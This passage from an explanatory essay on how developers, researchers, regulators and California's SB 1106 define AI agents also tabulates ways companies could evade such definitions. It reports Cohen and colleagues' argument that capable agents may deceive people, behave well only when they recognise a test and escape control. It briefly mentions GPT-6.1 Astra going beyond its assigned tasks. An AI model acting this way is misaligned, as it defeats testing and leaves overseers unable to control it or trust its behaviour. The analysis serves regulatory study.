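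A chatbot that has no tools but has learned to keep each user coming back for years shows the opposite mismatch. It falls outside Willison's definition, but its goal extends over a long time and could lead it to influence many parts of a user's life, the kind of breadth that worried McCluskey. This error is more serious because people might assume the chatbot was safe once developers had classified it as a non-agent.

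Developers had good reason to define agents by the loop. They write the loop and can point to it in the code, but they have to infer a trained network's goals from its behaviour. A loop with tools also gives a system many more opportunities to act on whatever goals it has. As more products include such a loop, though, it becomes less useful for distinguishing dangerous systems from the rest. Willison's definition helps programmers discuss how to build something, but their agreement on it only partly confirms McCluskey's prediction, because it doesn't settle how broad an agent's goals are.

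Cihon and colleagues also left the specificity of a system's goals out of their code-based scores, because it depends partly on the model, which they could not assess by inspecting the surrounding software.

### Long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a legal proposal, comes much closer to McCluskey's concern. It focuses on long-term planning agents, which a 2024 summary of the same title from CHAI, the research centre where Cohen worked, describes as advanced systems capable of strategic thought and action over extended periods. The category depends on how far ahead a system plans, so the single-program repair tool would fall outside it even if it ran tools in a loop all day.

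Cohen and colleagues argue that systems trained by reinforcement learning may have an incentive to deceive people or escape their control, and that the same incentive applies to long-term planning agents in general. They think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, because a capable agent could recognise a test and behave well during it, and a more realistic test might give it a real chance to escape. They therefore propose that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them and require developers to report on them.

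This makes the definitions of "long-term" and "sufficiently capable" very important. A regulator would have to apply these terms before a system existed, using its planned design, training and computing power. That is feasible if a company openly trains a system on goals that take years, but much harder if long-term planning emerges from training on shorter tasks, since the company itself might not expect it. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes basing rules on the sequences of actions that a system carries out autonomously. Regulators could observe these more easily, but only once the system was running.

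### How the law treats agents in 2026

Existing laws mostly don't define the line between agents and non-agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) surveyed eleven laws, policy frameworks and other publications and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Forkast's *What is agent compliance* also reports that no country had enacted a comprehensive statute on AI agents as of 2026.

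The European Union's AI Act covers agents under its general definition of an AI system, a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy". Its rules depend on the system's intended purpose and on whether a company provides the system or deploys it. The AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, also has no separate category for agents. Britain's data protection regulator says agentic AI has no formal legal definition, but describes it as systems that combine language models with other tools and can plan, reason, take actions and learn.

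Some official bodies define "agentic AI" more narrowly than developers do. The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves the term for a system that coordinates several smaller agents. In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) similarly distinguished "AI agents", which perceive and act with some autonomy to achieve specific goals, from "agentic AI", which generally means several such agents working together on complex objectives over extended periods. Under the OECD's definitions, a single coding agent would be an AI agent but usually not agentic AI, although companies use the two terms almost interchangeably.

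Osmond and Jego think most of these definitions miss the important change, from a model that answers once to one that runs in a loop with tools. They argue that a very advanced model used only to write text has no agency, while an older, smaller one that can repeatedly act on a live database is highly agentic. They developed their own definition from the documentation of six companies, so it unsurprisingly resembles the industry's.

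The claim that instructions and tools strictly limit a system, and so keep its purpose from becoming too wide unless it is programmed that way, is too strong. GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its assigned tasks, and tools do not confine a system to its intended purpose if it can misuse them.

California's legislature has tried to write a definition into law. The state Senate passed a bill, SB 1106, by 39 votes to none, and an Assembly committee considered it on 1 July 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), the bill defined agentic AI as "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output involves chance, that can do all three of the following:

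- pursue multistep or abstract objectives by dividing up or delegating tasks
- carry out actions, such as running code, using external tools or making purchases
- reach beyond its own network or command shell, or the user's

The bill expressly excluded systems that can respond only to direct instructions and have no such network or shell access.

The bill's immediate effects would have been modest, since it mainly required the state's emergency office to consider agentic AI when analysing risks. But other laws tend to reuse such definitions. California's legal definition of "artificial intelligence" took effect in January 2025 and appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes within eighteen months.

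The committee's analysis calls the bill's definition "neither simple nor broad" and proposes replacing it. It recommends defining a technology by what it does, because companies may soon change how they build it. It suggests that agentic AI could be defined as a system "composed of one or more agents" that can divide up tasks, adapt and act to achieve complex objectives. This definition is simpler, but it defines agentic AI partly in terms of agents, so a court would still have to decide what an agent is.

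### Getting round the definitions

Companies currently have a commercial reason to call their products agents, but strict rules for agents would tempt them to relabel or split those products.

The California bill would have been especially easy to avoid. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out that the word "stochastic" could exempt equally dangerous systems that work in other ways. A company might not need a new design, because setting a language model to always choose the most probable next word removes most of the randomness. The group also objected that a system had to have all three abilities to qualify.

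The bill tried to cover combined systems by counting what an AI can do "in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence". But a company could put planning in one program, actions in another and network access in a third. None of these would be agentic on its own, so the company could argue that none was working with other *agentic* AI. The advocacy group's own proposal would require only one of several abilities, but it applies to AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents", which seems to leave out a single powerful agent.

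The other definitions have weaknesses too. The examples in this table are hypothetical, and some would be easier to defend in court than others.

| Definition | By relabelling or a small change | By splitting |
|---|---|---|
| A model runs tools in a loop (Willison) | Make the user press "continue" before each step | Let a separate scheduling program restart the model after every action |
| The model directs its own processes (Anthropic) | Write a "fixed script" that tells the program to do whatever the model suggests | Have one model choose the steps and another carry them out |
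| The model decides the control flow (LangChain) | Describe the model's choices as recommendations | Put the decision in a small program that always accepts the model's answer |
| It works independently (OpenAI) | Add an approval button that users press without reading | Give each part a nominal human supervisor |
| At least three tool calls and write access (AI Agent Index) | Combine many operations into one tool, so that they count as one call | Give the model read-only access and let another program make the changes it proposes |
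| Long-term planning (Cohen and colleagues) | Describe a five-year aim as a series of monthly targets | Have each copy plan for an hour and leave notes for the next |
| Several coordinated agents (OECD's "agentic AI") | Call the smaller agents "tools" | Sell each agent as a separate product |
| Broad goals (McCluskey) | Write a narrow task description and leave the training unchanged | Give each part a narrow goal that serves one broad aim |

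Some of these changes would make a product safer, for instance if users carefully reviewed each step before pressing "continue". But no one can tell from the button alone whether they do. Cihon and colleagues found a similar problem in AutoGen, where one agent can consult a person while many others work without doing so.

Splitting a system into separate programs is harder to justify, because together they may do exactly what the system did before. A rule could prevent much of this by covering any group of programs that a company runs together to achieve a result, whatever the company calls them. Inspectors would then need to see how the programs connect, which would often require legal powers, since 23 of the 30 products in the second AI Agent Index are completely closed source.

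Such a rule would still be hard to apply when the parts belong to different companies. One firm may supply the model, another the software that runs it in a loop, and a customer the access to a bank account. Osmond and Jego criticize the EU's division between providers and deployers on these grounds, because a deployer who adds a loop and database access to someone else's model has created a very different system. Even without trying to evade the rule, each of the three could truthfully say that it had not built the whole agent.
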